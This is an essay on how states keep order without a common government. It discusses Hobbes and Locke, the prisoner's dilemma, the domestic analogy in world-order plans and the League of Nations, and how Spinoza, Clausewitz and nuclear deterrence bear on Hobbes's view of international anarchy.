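# Order without government among states, and the domestic analogy

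## States without a common government

The world has nearly two hundred states and no government over them. Inside most countries, the victim of a burglary can call the police and a company whose partner breaks a contract can sue, but states have nothing equivalent. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute between states only if they have accepted its jurisdiction, and the United Nations has no army of its own to use against a member that ignores it. Yet governments sign treaties and mostly keep them, post ambassadors in each other's capitals, and pass most years without fighting another state. How they manage this is one of the oldest problems in the study of international relations.

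The legal scholar Louis Henkin held that nations keep "almost all of their obligations almost all of the time". D'Amato writes that if any one sentence about international law has stood the test of time, it is Henkin's. The claim is a lawyer's judgement rather than a measured rate, but critics have largely accepted it as a description. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, agreed that states generally comply with treaties and do so with little enforcement, but they objected to the comfort others took from this. States write their own treaties, which often require little more than they would have done anyway. A government that promises to cut its fishing catch by an amount it had already planned to cut will keep its promise without being monitored. The good record is therefore weak evidence about what states would do if a treaty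 required a real sacrifice.

Peace is also the usual condition between states, though it is less secure than a few years ago. Uppsala University's Conflict Data Program recorded eight armed conflicts between states in 2025, up from two in 2023 and the most in any year since the series began in 1946 (*UCDP*, 2026). They included conflicts between Russia and Ukraine, Thailand and Cambodia, and Afghanistan and Pakistan, according to OPB's *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII* (2026). The 193 members of the United Nations make 18,528 possible pairs, so even in that record year roughly one pair in two thousand was fighting. This ratio somewhat overstates how peaceful the system is, because it includes pairs such as Paraguay and Mongolia that have little to fight about, and because a single war can do enormous harm. The war between Russia and Ukraine alone accounted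 for about 62 per cent of the world's battle deaths. But having a government does not guarantee peace either, since 57 of the 65 conflicts that involved any state in 2025 were between a government and an armed group.

### Anarchy, sovereignty and order

Writers on international relations use *anarchy* to mean the absence of a common government, not disorder. Whether anarchy leads to disorder is disputed, so the definition should not assume an answer.

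The parties are sovereign states. *Sovereignty*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines sovereignty as supreme authority within a territory. Authority here means a right to command, which an armed gang lacks however many people obey it. It is supreme because it stands above every other authority in the territory, as the constitution of the United States stands above the government of Pennsylvania. It is territorial because it covers the people who live inside the borders, whatever their nation or religion. Outsiders also may not interfere with how the sovereign governs. This immunity depends on their recognising it, much as a landowner's depends on a rule against trespassing. Anarchy among states follows, because a state that had to obey a higher authority in everything would not be sovereign.

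Sovereignty need not cover every subject. Members of the European Union decide their own defence but run their trade policy jointly under Union law. Its starting date is also uncertain. Historians have found important parts of a system of sovereign states long before 1648 and remnants of the older hierarchy long after. Many accounts begin with the Peace of Westphalia, the treaties that ended the Thirty Years War in that year, but those treaties do not prescribe such a system. When the European colonial empires broke up in the mid-twentieth century, the state became the only form of political community ever to cover the world's whole land surface.

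*Order* here means what the Australian scholar Hedley Bull meant by it, a pattern of activity that sustains the elementary goals of social life: security against violence, the keeping of agreements, and stable possession. *Peace* is narrower and means only the absence of war. Two peoples who have never heard of each other are at peace, but there is no order between them. Two states at war may still maintain some order by exchanging prisoners and respecting neutral shipping. *Justice* means that people get what they are due, and an order can be very unjust. The European powers of the late nineteenth century maintained order among themselves at the expense of Africans by keeping many of their agreements about how to divide Africa.

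### Hobbes's argument for a ruler

Thomas Hobbes, an English philosopher whose country had just been through a civil war, made the classic case for government in *Leviathan* (1651). He asks how people would live without a government, a condition philosophers call the state of nature. He argues from a fact about human bodies to the need for an absolute ruler, and each step depends on the one before.

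Hobbes holds that people are roughly equal. Some are stronger or cleverer than others, but the weakest can still kill the strongest, by stealth or by joining with others who face the same danger. His argument depends only on this shared vulnerability.

Hobbes identifies three causes of quarrel. The first is competition. Since nobody is clearly superior to the rest, everyone keeps hoping to get what they want, and when two people want something they cannot both have, they become enemies. The second is distrust, which Hobbes calls diffidence. Someone who plants a good field can expect others to come in a group and take it, along with his life or liberty. His most reasonable protection is to strike first and keep mastering people until nobody left is strong enough to endanger him. Because a few people enjoy conquest for its own sake, even those who would gladly live within modest bounds have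 to expand, since they cannot last long by defence alone. The third cause is glory. People want others to value them as highly as they value themselves, and will fight over a word or a smile that suggests otherwise.

The outcome is a war of everyone against everyone, though Hobbes means something particular by "war". Foul weather is not a shower or two but a tendency to rain over many days. War, likewise, is the whole period in which people know that others are willing to fight and have no assurance that they will not. Months may go by without a blow. (On this definition the Uppsala figures, which count actual fighting, would miss a good deal of the war in the world.)

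A constant threat of attack is enough to ruin ordinary life. Nobody will farm, build or trade if a larger group may take the proceeds, so there is no industry, shipping or learning, and life is "solitary, poor, nasty, brutish, and short". There is also no right or wrong, because injustice is the breach of a law and there is no common power to make laws. Each person may do whatever they judge necessary to stay alive. Since almost anything might turn out to be necessary, each person in effect has a right to everything, including other people's bodies.

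Hobbes argues that fear of death and the wish for a comfortable life give everyone a motive to leave the state of nature. By reasoning, people can see that each should give up the right to everything, on condition that the others do the same. But anyone who gives it up alone becomes prey to the rest, and the others' promises offer little security, because nothing breaks more easily than a man's word. People keep promises because they fear the consequences of breaking them, so someone must have the power to impose those consequences. They therefore agree with one another to obey a sovereign, either one person or an assembly, who makes the law, judges disputes and punishes.

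Hobbes wanted this power undivided and unlimited. *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains why. If subjects may decide for themselves when the ruler has gone too far, they return to private judgement and may fight over the answer. If some higher body decides, that body is the real sovereign, and the same question arises about its limits. But the duty to obey ends when the sovereign can no longer protect its subjects.

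As evidence, Hobbes offers the locked doors and armed travellers of his own country, the collapse of peaceful societies into civil war, and the peoples of America, whom he wrongly supposed to have almost no government. He adds that kings face each other in the same condition, though he thinks it causes less misery. This evidence does not settle which part of his argument best explains the conflict, and Hobbes scholars still disagree about it. People may be shortsighted and sacrifice their lasting interests to present ones, a proud or spiteful minority may ruin the peace for everyone else, or the situation may trap even perfectly reasonable people. Wiser or calmer parties might do without a ruler if either of the first two readings is right, but not if the third is.

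### Locke: law without a judge

John Locke, writing a generation later, agreed that people without a government would have reason to set one up, but not that they would be at war until they did. In *The Second Treatise of Government*, he holds that a law of nature, which reason can discover, already forbids them to harm one another in "life, health, liberty, or possessions". For Locke, promises bind them too. A bargain between a Swiss and an Indian in the woods of America obliges them both, though they share no ruler, because the duty to keep one's word belongs to people as people, not as members of a society.

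A law needs someone to enforce it, and in Locke's state of nature anyone may punish an offender, including people whom the offence did not affect. The punishment must be proportionate, going only as far as reparation and deterrence require. Locke recognises that people who judge their own cases will favour themselves and their friends, and that anger will make them punish their enemies too harshly. A later chapter of the treatise, also known as *Of Civil Government*, lists what the state of nature lacks: a settled and known law, an impartial judge, and a power strong enough to carry out the judge's sentence. Locke calls these defects "inconveniencies", a milder word than Hobbes would have used, and proposes government as the remedy.

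It follows that not every government improves on the state of nature. An absolute monarch also judges his own case, but he commands a multitude and nobody is entitled to question him, so Locke would rather stay in the state of nature than live under one. He thinks the rulers of independent states are already in that state, and that alliances do not take them out of it because only an agreement to form one political body could. In a line that the study guide LitCharts quotes, Locke describes the state of nature as people living together by reason "without a common superior on earth", and he insists that it is as far from a state of war as goodwill is from malice.

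Hobbes and Locke also mean different things by equality. Hobbes means equal power, in that anyone can kill anyone, while Locke means equal standing, in that nobody is by nature entitled to rule anybody else. People could differ greatly in strength and still be equal in Locke's sense, but his method of enforcement might then fail, because a right to punish is of little use against an offender whom the neighbours cannot overpower even together.

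### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has a compact model of the trap Hobbes described. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised it at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and tried it on two colleagues in early 1950. Albert Tucker later added the story that gave it the name "prisoner's dilemma". *Prisoner's Dilemma* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1997) tells a version in which a prosecutor holds two robbers in separate cells. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confessed goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both get early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor can only convict them of a minor firearms charge.

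For two states, staying silent might correspond to keeping a disarmament agreement, and confessing to rearming in secret. The usual names for the two moves are *cooperate* and *defect*. New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the standard points, with the first number in each cell going to state A:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

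If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A does better by defecting whatever B does. B can reason in the same way, so both defect and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had cooperated. This happens without either making a mistake or wishing the other harm.

A Hobbesian sovereign can remove the trap by changing the payoffs. Suppose a ruler fines every defector 3 points. Against a cooperator, defecting now brings 2 points and cooperating brings 3. Against a defector, defecting brings −2 and cooperating brings 0. Cooperating is therefore better whatever the other side does, as it would be under any fine above 2 points. The fine need not come from a ruler, however, and Locke's neighbours could impose it if they were willing and strong enough.

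In the model, the two sides meet only once and cannot decline to play, whereas states expect to meet again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a variant in which each side may opt out for a payoff between 1 and 3. Defection is then no longer always the best reply, because opting out is better than defecting against a defector. States can often opt out of a trade deal, but not out of an invasion.

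The dilemma also assumes that open conflict leaves both sides worse off than mutual cooperation. If A is strong enough to get 4 from mutual defection while B still gets 1, A prefers open conflict to mutual cooperation, which brings it only 3. B would still be better off if both cooperated, but A no longer faces a dilemma and has no reason to want a treaty or a ruler that would hold it to cooperating.

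### Does order need a ruler?

Three schools of international relations theory disagree over how far this applies to states. The English School, which includes Martin Wight, Hedley Bull and Adam Watson, holds that states form a society with common rules and settled practices but no government. Structural realists, most famously Kenneth Waltz, attribute states' behavior mainly to anarchy and the distribution of power. Constructivists such as Alexander Wendt reply that the effects of anarchy depend on what states have learned to expect of one another.

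They disagree partly about whether order needs a ruler, or whether something else can make it safe enough to keep a promise. A second question, whether order needs the parties to be roughly equal, gets less attention. Hobbes's people have a reason to make peace because any of them could kill any other, and it is hard to see what would restrain a party that had nothing to fear from the rest.

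## The domestic analogy: arguing from persons to states

Hobbes argued that persons need a ruler to live in peace, and many later writers have concluded that states need one for the same reason. Scholars call this step from persons to states the *domestic analogy*. Bull (1966), in *Society and Anarchy in International Relations*, described it as an argument from "the need of individual men to stand in awe of a common power" to the same need among states, and thought it unsound. If the argument is sound, order between states depends on the same conditions as order within them, and the institutions that keep the peace at home should be copied at the world level.

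Set out as premises, it runs:

1. Persons need a common power over them in order to live in peace.
2. States are like persons in the respects that create this need.
3. So states need a common power over them too.

States resemble persons in many ways that don't bear on the conclusion, such as being able to sign contracts and own property. The second premise requires them to be alike in whatever makes a ruler necessary. Hobbes thought a ruler was necessary mainly because anyone can kill anyone and nobody can rely on a promise without a power to enforce it.

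James Lorimer, a Victorian professor of law at Edinburgh, came close to stating the argument in this form. As Suganami (1985) reconstructs his reasoning in *Domestic analogy in proposals for world order, 1814-1945*, experience everywhere shows that persons need a legislature, courts and an executive to live orderly lives. States are like persons, so they need an international government with the same three branches.

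Most people who use the analogy want less than this. Some use it only to describe the problem, as Hobbes did when he pointed to kings as living examples of the state of nature without proposing a ruler over them. Others also use it to propose a solution, as the early eighteenth-century French writer the Abbé de Saint-Pierre did when he held that Hobbes's reasons for persons to unite into states were also reasons for states to form a union. Still others want to borrow a single device, such as a court or a police force. In the mid-nineteenth century the American William Jay proposed only that the next treaty between the United States and France should contain an arbitration clause. He argued that nations could go to a tribunal instead of fighting, as wronged citizens do.

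A union of states can leave its members sovereign or merge them into one world state. Suganami points out that, on a strict reading, only the first follows from the analogy. Hobbes's contract puts a ruler over persons who remain separate persons, whereas a world state would abolish the separate states it was supposed to pacify. Most writers ignore this difficulty and count both as uses of the analogy.

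### Plans for world order, 1814–1945

Suganami sorts the proposals of this period into five types. *Confederal* plans put a common government over states that remain sovereign, though many proposed much less than a full government. William Ladd, founder of the American Peace Society, wanted a congress and a court of nations but no executive. *Democratic confederal* plans, such as Lorimer's, have national parliaments choose the delegates, because their proponents distrusted diplomats who take orders from governments. *World-state* plans merge the existing states. The French social theorist Henri de Saint-Simon came close to this in 1814, when he proposed a European king and a two-chamber European parliament.

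The other two types depend much less on the analogy. *Welfarist* writers such as David Mitrany wanted many separate international bodies, each designed for a practical job such as transport or relief, with no constitution over them all. *Anarchical* writers rejected the analogy and relied on practices that had grown up among states themselves, including diplomacy, neutrality and even war.

The planners tended to model their world governments on familiar ones. Saint-Simon named the English constitution as his model, but his scheme also looks very like the charter that the restored French king had granted a few months earlier. Ladd's separation of powers was American, and Lorimer's international government had the basic structure of the English Parliament. Lorimer's Swiss-born rival J. C. Bluntschli seems to have worked from the German constitution of 1871. This weakens Lorimer's appeal to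 universal experience, since the planners were mostly generalising from the one or two governments they knew best.

### The League of Nations

The First World War turned such plans into policy. Before 1914 Lassa Oppenheim, a leading international lawyer, had opposed any organised enforcement of international law. In February 1919 he wrote that the war had "changed everything", and that if a state defied an international court and attacked its opponent, the proposed League of Nations would have to take the victim's side. Suganami traces several articles of the League's founding treaty, the Covenant, to domestic models:

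| Article | What it provided | Domestic model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Protection of members' territory and independence against aggression | The United States Constitution's promise to protect each state against invasion |
| 11 | Any war or threat of war concerns the whole League | Criminal law |
| 12 | A cooling-off period before war | An American plan for investigating labour disputes |
| 14 | A permanent international court | The English courts after the Wars of the Roses |
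| 22 | Supervised rule over territories taken from the defeated empires | Trusts, and the guardianship of children |

The evidence for some of these links is stronger than for others. Nobody who drafted the scheme for the conquered territories explained it by a domestic model, and Suganami infers the source from its wording. The criminal-law idea, however, is explicit in a letter by Elihu Root, a former American secretary of state, who wanted states to treat war as neighbours treat assault. Root wrote that a breach of contract between two men is no business of their neighbours, but that if one man assaults another, every neighbour has an interest in seeing the attacker arrested, because their own safety depends on restraining violence.

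The League began work in January 1920 and could not stop the aggressions of the 1930s. By 1940 Britain was the only great power left in it. Observers drew incompatible lessons from its failure. Leonard Woolf, who had campaigned for the League, thought its design was sound but its members had lacked the will to use it. The American political scientist Frederick Schuman thought it had not gone far enough and called for a world state. Edwin Borchard, an American lawyer, thought it had gone too far and preferred international law as it stood in 1914. The British historian E. H. Carr objected that it had copied nineteenth-century liberalism, which was failing even in domestic politics. Each view plausibly explained the League's failure, so that failure alone could not show which was right.

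A better test is whether the conditions for collective security, the central device, can be met. Under collective security, all members promise to act together against any member that attacks another. The conditions Suganami lists are demanding. Members must respond quickly even when this hurts their short-term interests, and must have no special friends or enemies among themselves. The aggressor must be fairly easy to identify. No member may be far stronger or far less economically vulnerable than the rest, and existing weapons must allow the others to overwhelm an attacker quickly. Suganami thinks it virtually impossible for these conditions to hold for long.

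The comparison with police fails on the condition about strength. Police can arrest a burglar because he is much weaker than they are, and the arrest seldom endangers the neighbours. A great power may be as strong as any coalition willing to face it, and the coalition may lose millions of lives stopping it. Woolf appealed to 4,000 years of experience in government, in which officials had hanged murderers since Sumer. The political scientist Inis Claude replied that governments' harder and more relevant task is to keep the peace among large, organised groups of their own citizens. They do this mostly by political bargaining, and when bargaining fails the result is civil war.

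A court can settle a legal dispute between states without resolving the conflict behind it. Hans Morgenthau, a lawyer who became a leading realist, imagined the United States and the Soviet Union quarrelling over the exchange rate for their diplomats' money. A judge could settle the quarrel if it were only about the rate, but if the two states were using it as a trial of strength, a ruling would leave the real conflict unresolved. Suganami therefore advises against giving an international court compulsory jurisdiction in present conditions. But he would keep the general ban on the use of force, which is also borrowed from domestic law, because it probably restrains states somewhat even without reliable enforcement. The League's record is strong evidence against an international police force, but much weaker evidence against everything else its founders copied.

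### Bull's first two objections

Bull's first objection is that states do not live in the condition Hobbes described, with no trade and no right or wrong. States trade with one another on a huge scale, and their governments appeal to legal and moral rules even when they break them. Only one part of Hobbes's description fits states, the standing readiness to fight. A defender of the analogy can answer that this is the part that matters, since a world with trade and treaties can still have a world war. That is true, but the defender then gives up much of Hobbes's argument. Hobbes held that misery and lawlessness follow from the lack of a common power, yet states have no common power and avoid much of both.

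The second objection concerns persons. Bull denied that fear of a government is the only thing that keeps order inside a country. People also cooperate out of self-interest, a sense of belonging to the same community, and habit. Some societies have kept tolerable order without a state. If this is right, the first premise is at best partly true.

Ladd had already accepted the analogy and used it to argue against an international executive. He thought domestic laws work mainly through fear of disgrace, and he pointed out that duels were rare in New England, where people considered them shameful. He expected war to become shameful too once states had a respectable way to settle disputes. Ladd was too hopeful about war, but his argument shows how much the analogy's conclusion depends on one's theory of domestic order. Writers will want an international police force if they credit the police with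 peace at home, but a congress and a court if they credit public opinion.

Bull concluded that international life resembles Locke's state of nature more than Hobbes's, since states, like Locke's individuals, have laws that they must interpret and enforce for themselves. The analogy can still be used to argue for world government, because Locke also recommended government, and Lorimer's legislature, courts and executive would supply almost exactly the three things that Locke found missing. But the need is less urgent on Locke's account. Hobbes's people must accept nearly any ruler, whereas Locke's can weigh the defects of having no government against the dangers of a bad one. Under a world government, those dangers would include having no other country to flee to.

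Walter Schiffer, a historian of international law, argued that a body like the League could work only if states were reasonable, in which case they would not need it. Suganami extends this reasoning to a world state. Peoples hostile enough to need coercion would keep a world state in constant danger of civil war, while peoples reasonable enough not to need it could live in peace without one. This leaves out the case that makes Hobbes's argument interesting, in which each side would gladly keep the peace if it could be sure that the others would. A government might provide that assurance without holding down a hostile population. But it would need enough support to come into existence, and governments that distrust one another are unlikely to hand over their weapons first.

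### Wolff, Vattel and Kant

Eighteenth-century philosophers argued over whether states already belong to something like a commonwealth. The German philosopher Christian Wolff held that nature unites all nations in such a commonwealth, which he called the *civitas maxima*, or supreme state. He thought it had a right to make laws for its members and to compel them to do their duty. It had no ruler, so Wolff imagined one who decrees whatever nations would agree to if they reasoned correctly. This fiction let him explain how a rule could bind a state that had never consented to it.

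Emer de Vattel, a Swiss diplomat who took over much of Wolff's system in *The Law of Nations* (1758), rejected this part of it. He argued that the members of a real commonwealth have given up some of their rights to the whole body, and somebody has authority to command them. States, in his view, have given up no such rights and have no such superior. They remain free and independent, and natural law and their own agreements bind them without any commonwealth. Vattel had the better argument, at least about peace, because an imaginary ruler cannot reassure a state that fears its neighbour, though it may help to explain why states have duties.

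Immanuel Kant is often cited as a model user of the analogy. In an essay of 1784 he wrote that the same unsociableness that drove persons into civil society reappears between commonwealths, and that each must expect from the others the evils that once oppressed individuals. But in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) he argued that although persons in a state of nature may force one another into a civil condition, states may not force one another under a wider constitution, because each already has a lawful constitution of its own. Kant thought that reason pointed towards a world republic, but since states did not want one, he proposed a voluntary federation with no power to coerce its members.

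Kant's point limits who may impose a remedy, but it does not show that states are safe without one, since a lawful constitution at home does not stop a foreign army. It also applies only to states whose constitutions are lawful. Burles (2022) argues in *Kant's domestic analogy* that readers have concentrated on the wrong comparison, and that the analogy organising Kant's political writings is between the law governing states and the law governing the whole world.

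### Critics who borrow

In the twentieth century the analogy fell into disrepute among specialists. *The domestic analogy debate* (Suganami, 1989) connects this with Carr and C. A. W. Manning. Carr's *The Twenty Years' Crisis* (1939) attacked the thinking behind the League so effectively that the analogy came to stand for everything wrong with that thinking. Manning, who helped establish international relations as a university subject in Britain, thought that the society of states was unlike anything else and that habits of mind formed by studying domestic life obscured it. He had a professional interest in this conclusion, since a subject that merely applied ideas from politics and law would have little claim to its own department. Bull, whom Manning influenced, called reliance on analogies a sign of "infancy in a subject" (quoted in *Reflections on the domestic analogy*, Suganami, 1986).

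Yet the critics of the analogy also borrowed from domestic society. Carr hoped that satisfied and dissatisfied states might learn to bargain as employers and trade unions had, with each side giving way when its position was weak or the other's demand was fair. Suganami observes that even Bull took the elementary goals that define order from domestic society and then looked for them among states. Some writers conclude that nobody can do without the analogy entirely, because part of the vocabulary of international relations comes from life inside states. A treaty, for example, is a kind of contract, and lawyers understood contracts first. But this argument justifies borrowing only words and goals, which is much safer than borrowing institutions such as a police force.

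Charles Beitz, an American political theorist, attacked the second premise on different grounds in *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979). He argued that trade and investment tie states together so closely that decisions in one country shape lives in another. States are therefore unlike the self-sufficient persons of the usual picture, each able to run its own life if the others leave it alone. Beitz also denied that states have the same claim as persons to be left alone, arguing that a state's claim depends on how justly it treats the people inside it.

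Many critics of the analogy say that states can manage without a government because they need one another less than persons do. If Beitz is right about interdependence, this argument is weaker. Rolf (2013), in *Order and Justice on an International Scale?*, takes up the point and adds that nuclear weapons and terrorism have left states less able to protect their citizens than they were in Hobbes's day. Rolf finds that Hobbes's reasoning fits the High Authority that six European states set up over their coal and steel industries in the 1950s, but he thinks the world as a whole is too unlike Europe for the same reasoning to apply.

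Michael Walzer instead uses the analogy to explain why aggression is wrong. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), he compares it to armed robbery or murder. A state's territory and independence correspond to a person's life and liberty, so a state may defend itself, and others may help it and punish the attacker. The League's failure does not weaken this argument, because an act can be a crime even where there are no police to prevent it. Beitz's objection still applies, however, because a person's right to life belongs to that person, while a government can claim independence as it kills its own citizens. Walzer bases the rights of states on the rights of their people, and allows outsiders to intervene against massacre.

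### What an analogy can prove

Manning said he would accept the domestic analogy "for once" when he argued that a system of collective security, like a state, needs enough willingness among its members to keep it going. Suganami replies that this is not an analogy, because every social arrangement needs people who are willing enough to operate it. The point therefore applies to collective security without any comparison between states and persons.

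The same distinction applies to Hobbes. The prisoner's dilemma concerns any two parties with a certain set of payoffs. If two states have those payoffs and meet only once, each does better by defecting, whether or not states resemble people. Resemblance to people cannot make this result apply to states that have other payoffs or expect to meet again. An analogy can be a reason to look for the dilemma among states, but one has to examine the states themselves to show that it is there.

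The domestic analogy also has alternatives, such as Kenneth Waltz's comparison of states with firms in a market. Bull's third objection was that states are very unlike persons. Even if the analogy is bad, its conclusion could still be true. States might need a common power for reasons that have nothing to do with persons, such as the destructiveness of their weapons.

Even a perfect likeness between states and persons would show only that they have the same problem, and states might solve it differently. Lorimer was confident in legislatures and courts, but he conceded that people might one day discover a self-adjusting balance of power, or some device nobody had yet thought of, that would guard against anarchy more cheaply than an international government.

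## Hobbes on why anarchy among states is more bearable

Hobbes compared states with persons long before Lorimer did, but he never concluded that states need a ruler. The comparison takes up only a few lines in chapter 13 of *Leviathan*. Hobbes writes that kings, being independent, are always in the "posture of gladiators", with their weapons pointing and their eyes fixed on one another. The weapons are the forts, garrisons and guns on their frontiers, and the eyes are their spies. He adds that this posture does not lead to the misery individuals suffer without a government, because kings "uphold thereby the industry of their subjects".

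"Thereby" refers to the posture of war. Hobbes claims that the guns on the frontier protect the farms and workshops behind it. He uses "industry" to mean productive work of every kind. A farmer under a government can expect to harvest what he sows, even if his king is on bad terms with a neighboring king.

Hobbes's remark undercuts the domestic analogy, because states that keep their people tolerably well off without a common ruler have much less reason than individuals to submit to one.

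Hobbes thought that states remained a danger to one another. Armitage (2006), in *Hobbes and the Foundations of Modern International Thought*, quotes a dialogue Hobbes wrote in 1666, in which a lawyer says that mutual fear may keep two nations quiet for a time, but that they will invade each other "upon every visible advantage". Hobbes's claim is about how people can live in a world of states, where he expected wars to continue.

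### Why Hobbes proposed no world ruler

Bull (1981), in *Hobbes and the International Anarchy*, thinks that a contract among sovereigns never occurred to Hobbes, and defends him against the many readers who have called this inconsistent. He argues that a main reason people unite, in Hobbes's account, is to form a group large enough to resist attack from outside, and mankind as a whole has no outside enemy. This deals with only half of the case for a ruler, since people also unite to stop injuring one another. Hobbes's remark about industry helps with the other half, because states can injure one another a good deal before life inside them becomes as bad as life with no government.

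Hobbes has more trouble with a world ruler who takes power by conquest. He holds that people whose sovereign can no longer protect them may submit to a conqueror who will. Bull points out that if a new Alexander had defeated every other government, Hobbes's individuals would apparently have to obey him. In the dialogue of 1666, one speaker asks why people would be worse off under a foreign conqueror if their own king may already take whatever he pleases. The other replies that he should remember the years after the Norman conquest, "when it was a shame to be an Englishman". Bull thinks this is a good answer, but that the argument of *Leviathan* doesn't support it.

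### Shelter inside the border

Later writers have found several reasons in Hobbes's remark, or added their own. Hobbes himself gives the first, which is that states protect productive life. Bull tests it by imagining that all states agree to disarm completely. Each would still want enough armed men to keep order at home. Those forces would then matter in relations between states, and some of the old danger would return. Few people would give up their police to remove it. The danger abroad and the safety at home come from the same institution, and Bull suggests that for Hobbes the safety may be worth the danger.

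Hobbes's point is persuasive but limited. He compares life under a state with life under no government, not with life under a world government, which might protect farms and workshops just as well. His remark therefore shows that states have less need than persons to leave the state of nature, but leaves open whether they would gain by leaving it. He also assumes that a government protects its subjects, so his point does not apply to people whose own government is killing them.

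The Genevan philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau thought, contrary to Hobbes, that the state of nature was worse among states than among individuals. In his *Discourse on Inequality* (1755) he agreed that states remain in a state of nature towards one another, but he held that this had made killing worse. He wrote that more murders were committed in a single day of battle than in whole centuries of the original state of nature over the entire earth. In his view, people had prevented small private wars by setting up governments that could fight enormous ones. In his unfinished writings on war he added that a state has no natural size, unlike a person, whose strength and appetite are limited. A state is large or small only in comparison with its neighbours, so it feels weak as long as any of them is stronger.

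Rousseau's arithmetic is doubtful, since a battle between nations kills more people than a brawl partly because nations contain more people. Each person's chance of dying by violence is the fairer measure, and Rousseau had no figures for that. But he was right that the industry kings protect also pays for their armies. The great powers could fight for years in the two world wars because farms and factories at home kept working. The protection that makes ordinary life possible inside a state can therefore also make wars longer and larger.

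### A commonwealth does not sleep

Baruch Spinoza, a younger Dutch contemporary of Hobbes, gave a second reason. He held that two commonwealths relate to each other as two men do in the state of nature, with one exception. A man must sleep every day, often falls ill, and finally grows old, so he cannot always guard himself. A commonwealth can always guard itself because its defence does not depend on any one member. Sentries take turns, and another general can replace one who dies.

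The exception weakens Hobbes's point that the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth. Stealth works best on someone who is asleep or ill, and a state with sentries is much harder to catch in that condition. But weak states can still combine against a strong one, as weak persons can.

Spinoza's exception concerns only how easily one state can surprise another. He still called states natural enemies, and thought that a treaty binds only while the fear or hope that produced it lasts. In his view, a state deceived after relying on a treaty should blame its own folly. But he also thought that as more states join a treaty of peace, each has less power to make war alone and more need to keep the terms.

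States also have something like illness. Jaede (2015), in *Nature and Artifice in Hobbes's International Political Thought*, points out that Hobbes likened rebellion to a sickness of the commonwealth and foreign invasion to a violent death. In the dialogue of 1666, the most visible advantage one nation can have over another is that its people obey their king while the other's do not. Spinoza's reason therefore holds for states that are reasonably united, but a country in a civil war may be nearly as exposed as a sleeping man.

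### War as a series of blows

Bull takes a third reason from Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general who wrote *On War*. Clausewitz observed that war is always a series of blows, never a single, instantaneous one, so the parties can reconsider after each. He added that the result is never final, because the loser may regard defeat as "a passing evil that can be remedied". Unlike a murdered man, a state can return after it has been destroyed. Poland's neighbours divided up the last of it in 1795, and it became a state again in 1918.

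People in Hobbes's state of nature strike first because they fear being killed if they wait. If the first blow cannot destroy the victim, the attacker gains less by striking early and the other side can wait more safely. A state that has lost a battle or a province may still have time to find allies or negotiate.

It is also less clear what death means for a state. The National Interest's *What Hobbes Really Said* sets out a standard objection to treating states as Hobbesian persons: a state can survive terrible destruction, and it can cease to exist because its members gladly vote to join another. East Germany ended in much this way in 1990, when its parliament voted to join West Germany. It is hard to name a single evil that states must avoid above all others, as Hobbes's persons must avoid death.

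Bull adds a fourth reason, that states are not equally vulnerable. This argument is separate from the first three because it concerns differences between states, not features that all states share.

### Peoples destroyed by conquest

The third reason depends on a difference between the death of a state and the death of its people. Jaede shows that Hobbes relied on this difference. In *Leviathan*, a final defeat dissolves the commonwealth and leaves its subjects free to protect themselves, including by submitting to the victor. A victor who wants to rule them has reason to keep them alive and win their trust. Rousseau similarly wrote that it is sometimes possible to kill a state without killing any of its members.

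A conqueror who wants the land but has no use for its people has much less reason to spare them. Hobbes knew of such cases. In his history of the English Civil War, he recorded that Cromwell subdued Ireland with "horrid executions", having killed or exterminated a great part of its people. *Leviathan* describes colonies as settlements in countries that either had no inhabitants or had lost them through war. Hobbes did say that settlers should not exterminate the people they found, but should make them live closer together and farm more intensively. But those people had no means of holding the settlers to this.

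Clausewitz's consolation that defeat may be a passing evil applies best when the winner wants a treaty, a province or new subjects, and gives little comfort to a people the winner would rather replace. Many of the peoples whom conquest destroyed also lacked what Hobbes and his contemporaries would have called a state, so a theory about relations between sovereigns could leave them out.

### Nuclear weapons

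Bull saw that nuclear weapons could undermine the third reason. A nuclear attack might be the single, instantaneous blow that Clausewitz thought impossible, and it could destroy a whole people along with their state. The philosopher David Gauthier had already discussed the problem in *The Logic of Leviathan* (1969). Jaede cites him among the Cold War writers who asked whether the spread of nuclear weapons would make states equally vulnerable. If it did, nuclear powers would be much like individuals in Hobbes's state of nature, each able to kill any of the others.

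By Hobbes's reasoning, states made vulnerable by nuclear weapons should want a ruler. Some people did reach that conclusion, and the legal scholar Grewal notes in *The Domestic Analogy Revisited* that even Hans Morgenthau came to support a world state because of the danger of nuclear war. Governments did not follow. Bull observed in 1981 that fear had kept the nuclear powers in the posture of gladiators rather than driving them to look for a way out. They had also worked out some rules for living together, on arms control, crisis management and the limits of each other's spheres of influence. Many people had even come to think that vulnerability made anarchy more tolerable, because it made war between the superpowers too dangerous to start.

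States probably differ from Hobbes's persons because they can retaliate after a fatal blow. A man killed in his sleep cannot hit back, so his enemy gains safety by killing him. A state under nuclear attack can still destroy the attacker if it has missiles in submarines at sea. Striking first does not remove the danger, so Hobbes's main reason for doing it disappears. Nuclear weapons may therefore have removed Clausewitz's reason while leaving Spinoza's in place, since a state's defence can outlast most of its members. This holds only if enough weapons would survive the first strike. Otherwise, each side again has a reason to attack first.

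Even when deterrence works, it protects a state's industry differently from the defences Hobbes described. The guns on his frontiers physically kept invaders away from the fields, whereas nuclear missiles mostly do not stop an attack and protect the fields only by threatening revenge. If the threat fails, a war might destroy the industry that made anarchy bearable. Bull called the hope for nuclear peace precarious, and the absence of nuclear war since 1945 is not enough to show that he was too gloomy, because a small yearly risk could easily produce no war over that period.

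Nuclear weapons have not made all states equally able to destroy one another. Only nine states have them today, and Bull doubted that the world would ever consist of states that could each destroy every other at once. Clausewitz's account of war still partly applies to most states, although a war between nuclear-armed states could ruin them too.
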